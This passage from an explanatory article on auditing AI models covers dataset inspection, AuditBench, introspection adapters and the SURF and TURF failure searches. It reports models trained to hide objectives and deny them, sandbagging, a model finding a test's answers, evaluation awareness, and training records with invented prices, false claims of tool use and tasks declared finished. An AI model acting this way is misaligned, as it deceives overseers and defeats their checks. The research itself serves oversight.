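The choice of attacks also favoured reading the data over behavioural tests. Several attacks worked only with a cipher, a trigger phrase or a particular system prompt, which an auditor could find in the dataset but would be unlikely to guess. Accidental defects often don't depend on a specific input like these. Reading a few examples was much less effective when the harm was encoded, spread through number lists or confined to 1% of the data. Summaries of the whole dataset solved the problem of rare examples. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, even when auditors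 had every tool.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A version of the model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not much use. Egler and colleagues counted this version as harmless because nobody had intended the damage, but a developer looking for accidental defects would want to know about it.

Repeating the audit helped more than most of the extra tools. When auditors could only inspect the data and question the model, a second auditor that reviewed ten earlier audits detected 49.4% of the harmful versions with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. This approach takes at least ten times as much work.

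### Auditing exercises with hidden behaviours

This kind of audit grew out of a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers in preference training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different access to the model and its data then tried to find the hidden objective. Egler and colleagues point out that the model was known to be misaligned in some way, so the exercise could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a normal model.

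Testing a single model also can't show which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

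In AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many different text openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activations helped less. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so AuditBench can't show how much the data would have helped.

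It does show that how a model learned a behaviour affects whether a tester finds it. The best tool reached 86.6% on models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Its gains were modest on models that learned from example conversations, and they largely disappeared where the training against confessing was stronger. An outside tester usually doesn't know which kind of data a developer used, so a clean result from the same tool can mean different things for two models.

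Another approach is to train models to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. The adapter should also work on a new copy whose behaviour is unknown.

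On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be very small. The adapter's reports include many false alarms. For two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of its reports described deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its reports on comparable models without that training.

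The researchers also tried the adapter on a rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours they checked, compared with two without it. It never mentioned the objective behind them, which was to please the reward model. The training documents described this objective, but someone reading only the model's reports would see a list of odd habits with no common cause.

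The method takes much more work to set up than to reuse. The adapter in the main comparison used about 600 fine-tuned models, but it can then check many new versions of the same base model. It works less well on behaviours that were already in that base model. In two such cases, 8% and 10% of reports were correct, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour afterwards. This is a drawback for anyone who receives only a finished model and wants to know what its original training did.

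### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting in the test as it would elsewhere. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a web research test, and found its answers. Inspecting the training data could not have revealed this, because the model obtained the answers while taking the test.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's system card, an improved detection program flagged three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several cooperating agents, the program flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the model could solve most of them without the leaks. More importantly, the original detection program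 had missed these solutions, and the scores alone did not reveal a problem.

Test recognition is a more serious concern in safety testing, where a model might behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis suggests that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so, so counting how often a model voices suspicion underestimates how often it recognises tests. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness and concluded that this awareness may modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests. It expects a much less aware version would have behaved only slightly worse. That estimate depends on having found the right internal signals, which testers can't check without access to the model's activations.

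Anthropic supplements the audit with a review of training records. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts are part of its training data, so reading them is a form of dataset analysis that also shows how the model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand attempts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. The review found invented stock prices, false claims to have used tools, and programming tasks declared finished when only some tests had passed. These records show behaviour outside the audit's scenarios, but many come from earlier versions of the model, and later training may have removed that behaviour. The recognition problem also affects these records, as the same system card has a section on the model suspecting during training that it was being tested.

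### What outsiders can inspect

For most leading models, outsiders can examine only the outputs and whatever the developer discloses. Anthropic's description of the data for Opus 4.6 lists broad categories: public web pages up to May 2025, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data generated within the company. Outsiders can't use this list to check whether the training data included a particular test question.

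Disclosures can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set. It replaced the card's scores on that set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. An outsider would have had trouble discovering the mistake from the model's answers alone.

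The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of a model's training data. Outsiders can learn from the summary what sort of material a developer used, but they need the text itself to check for a particular leaked question or wrong label. Some developers publish both. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a model that the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM consortium released on 3 December 2026 with the required summary, the training code and logs, versions of the model saved during training, and the data. The data from the last training stage was still in preparation. Its absence matters because developers often add question-and-answer material late in training, as the Soofi team did.

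Even a fully open project may have to withhold some data. The Soofi team publishes exact token counts for every source but only overall statistics for the text it licensed commercially. Outsiders found the GPQA questions because they were in a dataset that the team could publish in full.

### Combining the two in sequence

Defects are easiest to remove before training, when developers can search the data for test questions, check suspicious labels and try to forecast unwanted traits. Wang and colleagues' forecasting method evaluates a dataset as a whole without identifying the examples responsible, so developers who get a worrying forecast still have to find the cause.

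After training, a developer can work backwards from odd outputs to the training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found failures through the model's answers, traced them to patterns in the fine-tuning data, and retrained on altered data.

The search tool SURF needs only the ability to send prompts to the model being tested. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. In each round, a language model writes 360 prompts from random combinations of features, such as "uses formal language" or "mentions science", and a judge scores the answers. Features of the prompts that got the worst answers are more likely to be used in the next round. Running 15 searches in parallel for 5 to 15 rounds each takes 27,000 to 81,000 prompts. In one failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the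 right answer was 13.

Searching in this way can reduce the number of prompts needed to see a rare failure. If a search finds a type of prompt on which the model fails 2% of the time instead of 0.01%, about 150 prompts of that type give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. However, the results no longer measure how common the failure is. When SURF searched for unnecessary refusals by Haiku 4.5, all 75 prompts in its final selection counted as failures, but it had selected them for that reason.

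The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, so the researchers used Tülu 3, an open model with about 940,000 fine-tuning examples. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response. For a failed answer, TURF picks the description most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. It then counts which features are most common in the prompts that go with those responses.

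Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. Of the 1,000 training examples matched to this behaviour, 831 had formal and elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Someone who started with the data could have noticed this pattern, but would have had no reason to single it out from thousands of other coincidences. The count of 831 shows only a correlation, and a feature that is common throughout the data could also be the most frequent one among the matches.

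Murray and colleagues therefore tested another case by retraining. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that correct a false claim about an invention, such as a reply to a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model had apparently learned to reject any question in that form. The researchers trained versions with different numbers of these corrections and of similar questions with true premises. Removing corrections and adding true cases each made the model deny fewer true claims, and every version still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

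Retraining also showed, as the trace had not, that other examples contributed to the false denials. The 250 examples belonged to a larger set of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole set lowered the general rate of false denials. These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such habits afterwards, so a developer who repairs the fine-tuning data has to repeat the behavioural test on the finished model, preferably with prompts that were not used to find the fault.
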